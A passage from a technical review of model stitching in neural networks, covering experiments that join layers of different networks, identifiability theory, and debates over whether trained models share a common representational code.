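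Theory supports the inference that models with similar representations will stitch well. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched model's error on new data using kernel alignment, which measures how far two representations agree about which inputs are similar. Almudévar and Ortega found the same one-way relation when they compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained models. They measured similarity by how much of the variance in each layer's activations a map of the permitted kind could recover from the other layer. As similarity approached its maximum, nearly every stitched network kept more than 95% of the receiver's accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity also passed that mark, so low similarity did not imply poor stitching. All the models were fully connected or convolutional networks trained as supervised image classifiers, and the comparisons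 never paired one type with the other, so the results may not carry over to transformers or language models.

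## Stitching experiments in which the two networks share no code

If a connector only has to decode a label and write it in a form the receiver accepts, stitching should work even between networks that have nothing relevant in common. Smith and colleagues tested this with networks that had learned from different features, tasks or kinds of data, and with random vectors in place of a sender. Many of these stitches succeeded. Untrained senders also have no learned code to share, but they mostly fail on photographs.

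### Colour senders and digit receivers

The most controlled experiments used MNIST's handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Smith and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on several versions of the images:

- **Correlated:** each digit always has the same background colour, so either one gives away the label.
- **Digit:** the background colour is random, and the label is the digit.
- **Colour:** the digit is random, and the label is the background colour.
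- **Colour-Only:** the image is a plain coloured square, and the label is its colour.

They stitched the networks before each of the four residual blocks and before the final linear classifier, using the same 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation as Bansal and colleagues. They called a pair compatible if the stitched network was at least as accurate as the receiver.

They first trained and tested the connectors on Correlated images. Every sender was compatible with the Digit receiver at every joint, including those that had learned only colour. At the first joint, the Colour-Only sender raised accuracy from the receiver's own 97.8% to 99.9%.

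This result doesn't rule out a shared code, because a colour network may pass on the shape of a digit without using it. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the shapes. They took a receiver that classified greyscale digits with 99.0% accuracy, and trained and tested the connector on plain coloured squares. The receiver had to output one digit for red, another for green and so on. With a Colour-Only sender, the stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every joint.

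The extra percentage point means little, since plain colours are easier to classify than handwriting. The trained sender was also unnecessary, since an untrained ResNet-18 and the digit network itself each gave 100% at every joint when used as the sender. Almost any layer preserves colour, so the results mainly tell us about the receiver, which gave the required answers even though the input never contained a digit.

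Similar experiments cast doubt on the use of stitching to rank representations. The Digit sender raised the accuracy of a Colour-Only receiver on Correlated images from 68.6% to 98.5%. The Colour-Only sender also improved the Digit receiver, so ranking by stitching would make each representation better than the other. Stitching a Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, so the connector did more than align two halves that already matched. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* reports that training with task loss often gives a layer a higher similarity score with some other layer than with itself.

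Smith and colleagues looked for differences inside the stitched networks by estimating the rank of the activations in the receiver's first layer after the joint. When the joint was before the second or third residual block, Digit and Correlated senders produced clearly different ranks, though both were compatible with the receiver. The receiver therefore performed equally well on different activations.

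Penalising large connector weights did not expose the mismatch. With a mild penalty, a colour sender and a digit receiver still reached at least 99.9% at every joint. With stronger penalties, many of these stitches failed, but so did stitches between the colour network and itself.

Athanasiadis and colleagues found much the same with photographs. They added pixels to CIFAR-10 images, using colours that indicated the class, and trained senders that came to rely on these pixels. Without them, the senders scored only slightly above chance. Yet at deep joints the senders stitched well into a receiver trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with both direct matching and task-loss training.

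In another test, neither network had been trained on the added pixels, and the sender had learned a different set of classes. The connector still learned to use the pixels. When Athanasiadis and colleagues swapped the pixel patterns between classes, the stitched network's predictions matched the receiver's less often. A connector can evidently use information that passes through the sender even if neither network learned to use it.

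### Clustered noise

Smith and colleagues then replaced the sender with artificial activations. For each of ten classes, they drew a random vector with the same shape as the activations at the joint and with every coordinate between 0 and 1. They made 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class by adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each coordinate of the class's vector and clipping the results to the same range. A connector trained on these artificial activations made them fully compatible with a ResNet-18 Digit receiver.

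They did not check whether the classes were linearly separable, but the construction practically guarantees it. At one joint, the vectors have 64 × 7 × 7 = 3,136 coordinates. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages $\tfrac16$, so two centres are about

$$\sqrt{3{,}136/6} \approx 23$$

apart. The noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of at most about 0.1, so the midpoint between two centres is more than 100 standard deviations from each of them.

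There was no sender in this experiment, so the receiver does not need to share a code with one. But the noise vectors were not features of images, and the experimenters put the labels into them. A random network that processes real photographs would have to preserve whatever distinguishes a cat from a dog, and this experiment gives no evidence that it would.

### Larger networks and unrelated tasks

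The next experiments used ResNet-50 networks. In the table, joints 1 to 4 each come before one of the four groups of residual blocks, joint 5 comes before the final pooling, and joint 6 comes before the linear classifier. All figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly.

| Sender → receiver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
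| ImageNet (ten classes) → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet → Stylized ImageNet | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized ImageNet → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

The last column gives the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except for the Stylized receiver, where it gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs because that was higher. The connectors were always trained on the sender's data, so the stitched network's accuracy and the receiver's own accuracy are measured on different inputs. Accuracy on clustered noise can exceed the ImageNet receiver's own accuracy because the noise is easier to classify than photographs.

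**Noise.** With 1,000 noise clusters, one for each ImageNet class, stitching failed at the first two joints and worked from the third onwards. Smith and colleagues suggest that longer training might have helped. The 56 × 56 grid at the first two joints may also matter. The noise has no spatial structure for a convolutional receiver to exploit, and a 1×1 connector can only recombine the channels at each position. The average of a noise channel over so many positions is typically within about 0.005 of 0.5 for every class. Smith and colleagues raised a similar possibility for VGG19, where noise stitched poorly into some colour receivers at an early joint with a 32 × 32 grid.

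In the birdsong experiment, the receiver had learned to identify ten kinds of bird from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. The sender was an ImageNet classifier, and the connector had to match ten classes of photographs to the ten birds. Accuracy exceeded the receiver's own only at the last joint, where it reached 88.4%. As the previous section showed, a stitch at that joint amounts to a linear readout of the sender, so the birdsong network contributed little more than ten output slots. The result therefore shows that the ImageNet features can distinguish ten ImageNet classes.

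The poor results at early joints are more informative. The receiver has to do most of the recognition there, and layers trained on spectrograms did it badly. Pairs of networks trained on photographs stitch well at similar depths, so their success depends on more than a decodable label at the joint. But the connectors were trained for only 20 passes through the data, with no tuning, which may have lowered the early scores.

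**Stylized ImageNet** changes the local textures of each ImageNet picture so that they no longer predict its class. A network trained on it has to rely on shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture. The ordinary network worked as a sender from the third joint onwards, but when the Stylized ImageNet network was the sender, accuracy never came close to the ordinary network's 76.13%.

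Smith and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the Stylized network's low accuracy on its own task, 56.18%. Training must also be partly responsible, because the network's own classifier is a linear readout with that accuracy. A connector about as good should therefore exist at the last joint, but training produced one with 49.17% accuracy. The stitch succeeded at every joint when judged against a weaker baseline, the ImageNet receiver's 7.15% accuracy on the stylised pictures.

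**Shifted labels.** Another test used a single network as both sender and receiver, so the two halves shared a code perfectly. Smith and colleagues shifted every label by one, which meant the connector had to override that code and make the receiver classify a 7 as an 8. At late joints, the stitched network matched the original's accuracy of 99% on greyscale digits and 100% on Colour-Only and Correlated images.

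At early joints, the greyscale network always lost some accuracy, while the Colour-Only network sometimes scored 100%. The difference plausibly comes from the labels, because a map that acts on each position separately can change red into green but can't easily redraw the strokes of a 7 as an 8. This suggests that early stitches of digit networks depend on passing on the strokes, since the digit itself is not yet available at each position.

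Smith and colleagues also stitched image autoencoders. They joined an encoder for pictures of clothing to a decoder for handwritten digits, and the stitched network produced recognisable digits. When the connector learned from random pairs of images in matched classes, such as bags with zeros, the digits were blurry. The connector had apparently learned to produce roughly the average digit of each class, much as the decode-and-write construction would. A second method paired individual encodings instead of classes and gave clearer digits. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Smith and colleagues judged the results only by eye.

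### Clusters as the explanation

Smith and colleagues argue that well-separated clusters are largely enough for stitching. They contrast this explanation with the Platonic representation hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Smith and colleagues think such convergence may be real, but that it can't explain why noise stitches into an ImageNet classifier.

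They tested the role of clustering by increasing the noise around each centre, using one digit receiver and one colour receiver cut before the third residual block:

| Noise per coordinate | Digit receiver | Colour receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| 1.0 | 96.0% | 96.6% |

Accuracy fell as the clusters spread, as expected, but the clusters probably did not overlap much in the full space. Where the two networks are joined, a standard ResNet-18 has 128 channels on a 4 × 4 grid, or 2,048 values. By a rough calculation that allows for the clipping, the midpoint between two cluster centres is about eight standard deviations from each centre at the highest noise level, so a linear readout of all 2,048 values would hardly ever be wrong.

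For a readout of the 128 channel averages, the figure is only about two standard deviations, down from about four at a noise level of 0.5. A 1×1 connector is closer to this kind of readout because it cannot weight positions differently. The measured decline therefore seems to follow how well this connector can decode the clusters, which is a stricter condition than their being separable at all. The failures with ImageNet noise also show that clustering isn't sufficient at every joint.

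### Untrained senders

Bansal and colleagues used an untrained sender as a control, to check that the connector was not learning the task by itself. They stitched the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-18 to the upper layers of a trained one on CIFAR-10, and ran a similar control on ImageNet. The penalty was low at the earliest joints and high at later ones. CKA followed the same trend, with the untrained and trained networks most alike in their early layers.

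Hernandez and colleagues made the same check with an untrained copy of each of their sixteen small ResNets. Accuracy was low except at the ends of the networks, where an untrained sender could work if both joints were near the input, and an untrained receiver could work if both were near the output. The receiver could work there because the connector had to produce the right answer through only a few random layers.

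Since then, *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* has proposed stitching from a randomly initialised network as a way to measure unwanted learning by the connector.

Smith and colleagues got more favourable results on simpler data. An untrained ResNet-18 worked with Correlated images as well as plain colours. On the Correlated images it beat the Digit receiver's own accuracy, though trained colour senders did better still. When the background colours were random and only the digit gave the label, an untrained VGG19 got worse with depth, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments. With small convolutional networks similar to LeNet, an early digit classifier, an untrained sender failed at first but succeeded in some repetitions with different random weights.

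### Why noise succeeds where untrained networks fail

These results are consistent if stitching accuracy depends on how well the permitted connector and the receiver's remaining layers can recover the label from the sender's activations. The label is very easy to recover from clustered noise, and a plain colour passes through random layers almost intact. The class of a photograph is much harder to recover from random features, and the best readouts use thousands of random features from shallow networks. A ResNet-18 has only 64 to 512 channels, and each further random layer distorts the similarities between images. The penalty can still be low at the earliest joints, because the connector can partly undo the random layers and leave the receiver to compute the label.

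Smith and colleagues tested part of this account directly by training linear readouts on untrained ResNet-18 networks. For plain colours, the readouts and the stitched networks were 100% accurate at every joint. For greyscale digits, readout accuracy fell from 97.9% at the first joint to 82.9% at the last. With the same digits, an untrained sender stitched into a Colour-Only receiver did worse than a sender trained on digits.

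When only averaging and a linear classifier follow the joint, stitching is equivalent to a linear readout, so a high penalty with a well-trained connector means that linear readability is poor.

The rest is inference. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Hernandez and colleagues measured readouts of their untrained senders, so the claim that the labels were poorly decodable at intermediate joints relies on readouts of other random networks. The effect of narrowness is also untested, because none of these experiments varied the width of an untrained sender at fixed depth. If the account is right, much wider random senders should stitch better at late joints. It is also plausible that connectors undo the first random layers, but Hernandez and colleagues proposed this explanation without testing it.

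A further experiment by Bansal and colleagues suggests that untrained layers preserve enough information about the class for a trainable network to use, although a linear connector and a frozen receiver could not extract it. They froze the lower layers of an untrained ResNet-164 and trained all the layers above them from scratch. The resulting network could perform about as well as one with trained lower layers.

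The untrained control is good evidence that the connector does not learn the whole task. But the control does not distinguish between stitching that works because the networks share a code and stitching that works because the label is easy to decode from the sender's activations, since training the sender could produce both. Smith and colleagues describe the connector and receiver together as "a complex but fixed probe". On that view, a trained sender succeeds because training has made the label easier for this particular probe to decode.

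### From images to language

A connector can also join networks that handle different kinds of data. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) stitched frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen language model with six billion parameters trained only on text. They used a single linear map to turn the image features into a sequence of vectors in the space the language model uses for input words. They trained the map on about three million captioned images, then used the language model to describe new images or answer questions about them.

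The encoders differed in how much language their training involved. CLIP was trained on images with captions, NF-ResNet-50 on images with class labels, and BEIT on images alone. Merullo and colleagues also tested a BEIT encoder with further training on class labels, and two encoders with random weights. The caption score in the table, CIDEr-D, rewards informative words that also appear in human captions. For the questions, the language model's input began with four worked examples. The last column shows how often a caption named the right animal, out of 50 kinds.

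| Image encoder | Caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | – | 37.0% | – |
| NF-ResNet-50, random | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEIT, random | 5.2 | – | – |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| BEIT, further trained on labels | 51.0 | – | – |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

The random encoders contributed almost nothing. With a random NF-ResNet-50, the language model answered questions about as well as it did without an image. Small exceptions included questions about which room a picture showed, where accuracy rose from 15.0% without an image to 19.9%, compared with 65.9% with CLIP. Overall, the question scores are a weak measure of what the connector transfers, because the language model could guess many answers and did worse with BEIT than without an image.

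Merullo and colleagues interpret the success of the trained encoders as evidence that language and vision models represent concepts with similar structure. The results with random encoders rule out the linear map having learned to caption images on its own. But decoding and writing could still explain much of the result, because a map with thousands of inputs and outputs is large enough to decode many concepts separately. For instance, it could detect a dog and write a vector that leads the language model to produce "dog", even if the two models arranged their concepts quite differently.

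Several of their findings fit this alternative. Further training on class labels more than doubled BEIT's caption score, as we would expect if captions depend on how readable the categories are. Merullo and colleagues also trained linear readouts on the same captioned images, and the language model could generally name an object when a readout could recover its category from the encoder. Finally, the similarities between ten kinds of animal in GPT-J correlated only very weakly with those in the image encoders.

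The mistakes are harder to interpret. When BEIT led the language model to name the wrong animal, it usually named a close relative of the right one. On a scale of taxonomic similarity from 0 to 1, BEIT's mistakes averaged 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the random NF-ResNet-50. Merullo and colleagues conclude that coarse visual concepts transfer even when exact names do not. That seems right, but a readout that confuses similar-looking animals would produce the same pattern even if the two networks arranged concepts differently.

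*LeVLJEPA* (2026) repeats the random-encoder control with two frozen language models, Llama-1B and Qwen-1.5B, and replaces the connector with a more flexible one, a small nonlinear network. The connector was trained separately for each of three visual question-answering benchmarks, and every pretrained encoder still outperformed the random one by a wide margin.

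## Tests that tell label decoding apart from a shared code

Label decoding and a shared code both predict a low penalty when a connector is trained on labelled images and tested on new images of the same classes. An experiment can tell them apart only by training the connector without labels, requiring it to carry more information than the label, or testing it on something it was not trained for. Theory gives some reason to expect a shared code, at least in the last layers of networks with many possible outputs.

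### Linear identifiability

A model is identifiable if its outputs determine its internal workings. Neural networks are not identifiable in the strict sense, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a weaker property for models of the form

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

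Here $f(x)$ is the representation just before the final linear layer, with $M$ coordinates, and $g(y)$ is that layer's weight vector for label $y$. Ordinary classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and label, and the labels are diverse enough, then one invertible matrix $A$ relates their representations $f$ and $f'$ by $f'(x) = Af(x)$ for every input $x$.

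The proof takes a few lines. Divide the probability of label $a$ by the probability of label $b$. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is $(g(a)-g(b))\cdot f(x)$, which must be equal in the two models. Now choose $M$ pairs of labels and write the differences between their weight vectors as the columns of $L$ for one model and $L'$ for the other. This gives

$$L'^\top f'(x) = L^\top f(x),$$

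and if both matrices are invertible, $A = (L'^\top)^{-1}L^\top$. With one feature and two labels, for example, suppose the difference $g(a)-g(b)$ is 2 in the first model and 4 in the second. The first model's feature must then be exactly twice the second's at every input.

An invertible $L$ requires at least $M+1$ labels, which limits what the theorem can contribute to the stitching debate. A ResNet-18 has 512 features before its classifier, but CIFAR-10's ten classes provide only nine independent differences between class scores. Equal outputs therefore guarantee that two networks match on only nine combinations of those features, which a label-decoding connector supplies anyway. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a ResNet-18 can meet the condition, but a ResNet-50, with 2,048 features, cannot. The smallest GPT-2 meets it easily, with 768 features and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

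Roeder and colleagues also checked how closely real training approaches the ideal, in which an invertible linear map relates two representations. They used canonical correlation, finding the linear combinations of the two representations that correlate best and averaging their correlations. This average equals 1 in the ideal case. On an artificial problem with 18 classes and two features, it rose close to 1 during training. For networks trained without labels on CIFAR-10, it increased with more data and more hidden units. In four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more alike than the three earlier layers tested, as the theorem would suggest.

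### Models with nearly equal outputs

Two separately trained networks never have exactly equal outputs. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) showed that the theorem's conclusion can fail badly when the outputs are only close. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy from using one model's probabilities in place of the other's.

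In their construction, every label's weight vector has length $\rho$, and each input's representation is closer in direction to its own label's vector than to any other. A second model shuffles the weight vectors among the labels and moves each input's representation to match its label's new vector. As $\rho$ grows, both models give nearly all the probability to the same label, so the divergence approaches zero. The representations do not change with $\rho$, and for some shuffles no linear map relates the two models' representations. Raising $\rho$ from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

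Nielsen and colleagues found a similar shuffle in two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with only two features before the final layer. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This is weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because the divergence between the two was about 1.1, so they performed equally well but weren't nearly identical. A linear map also can't rearrange ten clusters freely in two dimensions, though it can put them in any order when there are 512 features and the cluster centres are linearly independent.

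A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) compared the logits, the scores that go into the softmax, after centring them to have mean zero. If the mean squared difference between two models' logits is small enough, their last-layer representations are close to linearly related. The KL divergence bounds this difference only through the factor

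$$\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the smallest probability that either model gives to any label. If $\tau$ is 1 in 10,000, a divergence of 0.001 still allows a mean squared difference of about 3,400, which is no constraint in practice.

Small "student" networks trained to imitate the probabilities of a larger "teacher" could also match its predictions while losing concepts that a linear readout could recover from the teacher. Students trained on the teacher's logits kept more of these concepts. Connectors are usually trained on cross-entropy, so a stitched network could nearly match the receiver's probabilities while using a different code. Comparing logits would be a stricter test, although with ten classes it would still cover only nine dimensions.

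### Earlier layers

Most joints come well before the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extended the theory to them. Suppose that training determines a network's outputs, and that the layers above the joint change the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most $1+L$ in either direction. Two trained networks then have the same activations at the joint, up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

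$$\varepsilon = c\,\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta,$$

where $c$ and $\Delta$ do not depend on the model. If the upper layers preserve distances exactly, $L=0$ and the error is zero. A distortion of just 10% already allows an error of $0.46\,c\Delta$.

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on distances is hard to test. Classifiers seem especially likely to violate it, because their upper layers pull images of the same class together. If two different photographs of cats end up at nearly the same point, $L$ must be very large and the bound is almost uninformative. The theorem suits autoencoders better, since they have to keep different inputs apart to reconstruct them.

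*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) describes every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network, $\hat y = W_2W_1x$, and so shows exactly how hidden activations can differ between networks with the same outputs. Suppose the input is $(x_1, x_2)$ and the target is $x_1$. One network can have the hidden activations $(x_1, 0)$ and output the first activation. Another can have $(x_1+x_2,\ x_2)$ and output the first activation minus the second. Both compute the same function. A linear map can turn the second network's activations into the first's, but no map can do the reverse, because the first network has discarded $x_2$.

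Braun and colleagues could not describe every solution for nonlinear networks, but they found that hidden activations in these networks can also change without changing the predictions. They altered the weights of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image.

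Training favours some of these solutions over others. In the linear case, the solutions most robust to noise in the weights have task-specific representations, which are identical up to a rotation or reflection. Neither robustness to input noise nor low error on new data has this effect. Networks may therefore converge on similar representations because training favours small weights, even though the task doesn't require this similarity.

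Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, reached a related conclusion by training pairs of two-layer linear networks on independent noisy samples. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples per input dimension and $s$ the ratio of signal to noise. The correlation between what two networks learn approaches

$$\rho = \frac{s}{s+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}\ \ (\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha s}{s+\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\ \ (\alpha<1).$$

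With $s=5$ and 200 input dimensions, the correlation between the networks is 0.36 with 100 examples and 0.56 with 250. By the standard formulas for this kind of regression, the error on new data is 0.70 of the signal's variance with 100 examples and 0.80 with 250, so the networks that predict better are less alike. Umar and Laio found the same separation between accuracy and alignment in nonlinear networks and on real data, so good accuracy in two networks is not in itself a reason to expect a shared code.

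### The claim that models converge

The broadest case for a shared code is the Platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which covers networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input. In their account, the inner product of two representations should reflect how much more often the corresponding events occur together than chance would predict:

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}.$$

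Their evidence was that more capable models resemble each other more. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that this trend is limited to one measure, nearest-neighbour overlap, which counts how many of the inputs closest to a given input in one model are also among the closest in the other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures simply because they are wider or deeper. They corrected for this by comparing each score with scores obtained after shuffling the two models' inputs so that no real correspondence remained. After the correction, convergence largely disappeared in measures of overall geometry, such as CKA. Agreement about which inputs are neighbours survived, even between image and text models, but agreement about the distances between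 those neighbours did not. They propose that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Neighbour overlap can detect similarities beyond the class labels. Suppose we compare two classifiers on 10,000 images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, using ten neighbours per image. Unrelated representations would share about 0.1% of neighbours, and representations that matched only in how they grouped images by class would share about 1%. A much higher overlap must come from similarities within classes, though these could be as simple as colour or pose, and an untrained network might preserve them too. High overlap also does not imply that a linear connector exists, because a nonlinear map can preserve neighbourhoods.

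Two philosophical replies reject more of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but objects that representations can't converge to a probability distribution over events, because such a distribution is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations alone cannot settle what a representation is about, and that part of the reported alignment may be spurious. For stitching, the statistical correction matters more than either argument. After the correction, some evidence of common structure remains, but it is weaker than originally claimed and does not show that a particular connector uses that structure.

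### Direct matching

The simplest way to stop a connector from decoding labels is to train it without them. Direct matching does this by fitting the connector to the receiver's own activations. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity compared direct matching with task-loss training on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers, all trained on CIFAR-10.

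They tested whether each method could identify the right layer. Within one network, a layer should be more similar to itself than to any other layer. Between two networks of the same design, it should be most similar to the layer at the same depth. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the ResNet, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% for the transformer, which has twelve.

| Measure of similarity | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
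|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task-loss training | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Distance after direct matching | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

In the task-loss experiment within a single network, each connector started from a direct match, which is the identity when a layer is stitched to itself. Training then moved some connectors away from a perfect translation and raised the accuracy of others that joined different layers.

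Balogh and Jelasity also trained a detector for each receiver layer to distinguish its normal activations from unusual ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate the outputs of task-loss connectors from real activations. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its outputs looked normal to the detectors.

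We would expect these results if task-loss connectors decode labels, since any layer with a readable label could then replace many others. But the results do not show that the networks lack a shared code, because task-loss training departed from the shared code even when a layer was matched with itself. The experiment therefore weakens the case for task-loss stitching as a measurement more than it weakens the hypothesis of a shared code. The results are also less clear for transformers, because even direct matching between two transformers did barely better than guessing.

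A successful direct match shows that the receiver's activations can be linearly recovered from the sender's. This can happen without a shared learned code, for example when late-layer activations consist mostly of class clusters. If differences between class means account for 90% of the variance, a connector that transmits only the class can explain that 90%. Subtracting each class's mean from both sets of activations before measuring the match would remove this contribution.

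The other possibility is that the sender keeps most of its input. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues found that how well one network's activations predicted another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each had reached, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. Senders that kept irrelevant information predicted other networks best. The random first-layer filters described earlier, which can reproduce a trained first layer exactly, are an extreme case.

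Mai and colleagues tried label-free training on much larger models. They fitted connectors from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 on unlabelled satellite photographs, then trained a linear readout on the stitched network's final features. With stitching at layer 2, accuracy was 49.4% when the connector was trained to match activations at the joint and 51.4% when it was trained to match the final features. Readouts of the original models scored 46.7% and 53.5%. Since the connector was trained without labels, label decoding can't be the whole explanation. However, this isn't a clean test of a linear code, because the connector was nonlinear and a layer so close to the input probably still contains most of the image.

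In the same study, Mai and colleagues controlled for the connector's own contribution by inserting an identical trainable connector into DINOv2 alone and into SigLIP2 alone. After training on both the final features and the labels, the networks stitched from two models beat these controls at every joint tested, so the sender and receiver must have contributed complementary information. This is good evidence that the two models can work together, but they don't, by definition, share that complementary information.

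### Images that the sender cannot tell apart

Direct matching can also give high scores to networks that rely on different cues, so Athanasiadis and colleagues designed a stricter test based on what each network ignores.

For every training photograph, they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same sender activations at the joint as the photograph. The receiver may still respond to the two images quite differently. They then trained the connector on the synthetic images, with the receiver's own responses as targets, and tested it on ordinary photographs. If the two networks ignore the same differences, the targets are also correct for the photographs, and the connector works. Otherwise, the connector learns the wrong responses for the photographs.

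The receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The four senders were the receiver itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network first trained without labels, and one of the pixel-reliant networks described earlier. In ordinary stitching, all four agreed well with the receiver at deep joints. In the new test, agreement fell more steeply with each successive sender in that order, and with the pixel-reliant sender it quickly dropped to chance.

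When the connector was trained on true labels instead of the receiver's responses, the synthetic images worked about as well as photographs. The label was therefore still decodable from the sender's activations, but the correspondence with the receiver had broken down, so this result distinguishes label decoding from a shared code.

The test also made connectors rely much less on added pixels that neither network had learned to use. Athanasiadis and colleagues got similar results with a VGG-16, two vision transformers and a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause mistakes, agreed with each other more than ordinary networks did.

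Passing this test is strong evidence of a shared code, because the networks must discard the same information as well as keep the same information. Failing it is weaker evidence against one, because the synthetic images begin as noise and may look nothing like photographs. Two networks could share a code for every natural image and still encode these images differently.

### Connectors without labels or pairs

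In 2022, Moschella and colleagues proposed relative representations, which need no trained connector between the networks. The experimenter chooses reference inputs, called anchors, and replaces each activation vector with its cosine similarities to the anchors' vectors. If an input lies at 30 degrees to one anchor and 60 degrees to another, its new coordinates are about 0.87 and 0.5, and rotating the whole space leaves them unchanged. Upper layers trained on one network's relative coordinates can then take another network's relative coordinates directly as input. The idea, as Almudévar and Ortega summarise it, is that distances and angles matter more than absolute positions.

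For classifiers, the method can succeed even if the networks have nothing in common except the classes. Suppose both networks have reached the geometry of neural collapse, with all images of a class at one point and equal angles between the classes. With ten classes, any image has a cosine of 1 with an anchor of its own class and $-\tfrac19$ with the others, in both networks, so the relative coordinates match perfectly. The anchors act as labels, because the same anchor images identify the corresponding clusters in both networks. The method is more informative when inputs of the same class keep different relative coordinates, or when there are no classes.

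In 2025, Jha and colleagues also removed the anchors. They translated between the embeddings of different text models, the vectors that represent whole passages, without any passage that both models had encoded. Their translator is a neural network with no labels to decode. It learns to produce vectors that resemble the target model's, and to recover the original vector when it translates there and back.

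Class clusters alone could not make this translation work. If ten equal-sized clusters all lie at equal angles, all $10!$ ways of pairing the clusters in one model with those in the other fit equally well. A translator can find the right pairing only if the clusters are arranged unevenly in the same way in both models, for instance because texts about law lie nearer to texts about politics than to recipes. Success is therefore good evidence that text embeddings from different models share structure. It is not evidence that this structure is linear, because the translator is nonlinear. The finding also may not extend to the intermediate layers of image classifiers, where most of the disputed stitching results come from.

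### Narrower connectors

Restricting the connector should make it harder to fit a translation between layers that don't share a code. Almudévar and Ortega compared affine connectors with two narrower families: approximately orthogonal maps, which rotate and reflect, and the same maps with a change of overall scale allowed. As expected, wider families recovered more of the variance in one layer from another. The earlier finding that layers can stitch well without this kind of similarity held for all three families.

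An orthogonal connector can succeed even when two networks' representations don't match in detail. Under neural collapse, for example, ten class means sit at equal angles in each network, so one set can be rotated and scaled onto the other in any order, even one that pairs the wrong classes. Requiring an orthogonal map also doesn't rule out success between untrained networks, because two wide random layers of the same design are approximately rotations of each other. Orthogonal maps are a better test when the score measures how well they reproduce the receiver's activations within each class.

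Permutations are a much narrower class of maps because they can only reorder units. If a permutation succeeded, it would mean that each unit in one network has its own counterpart in the other. Failure would tell us little, because a 45-degree rotation of two features keeps all their information and no permutation can undo it. Almudévar and Ortega did not include permutations in their comparison. Applying independent component analysis first, as Nelson and colleagues do, could make such a test fairer. This method looks for directions in which the activations vary independently. In theory, it removes the rotation and leaves only the order and signs of the components undetermined. Nelson and colleagues found that it resolved much of the linear mismatch between pretrained models.

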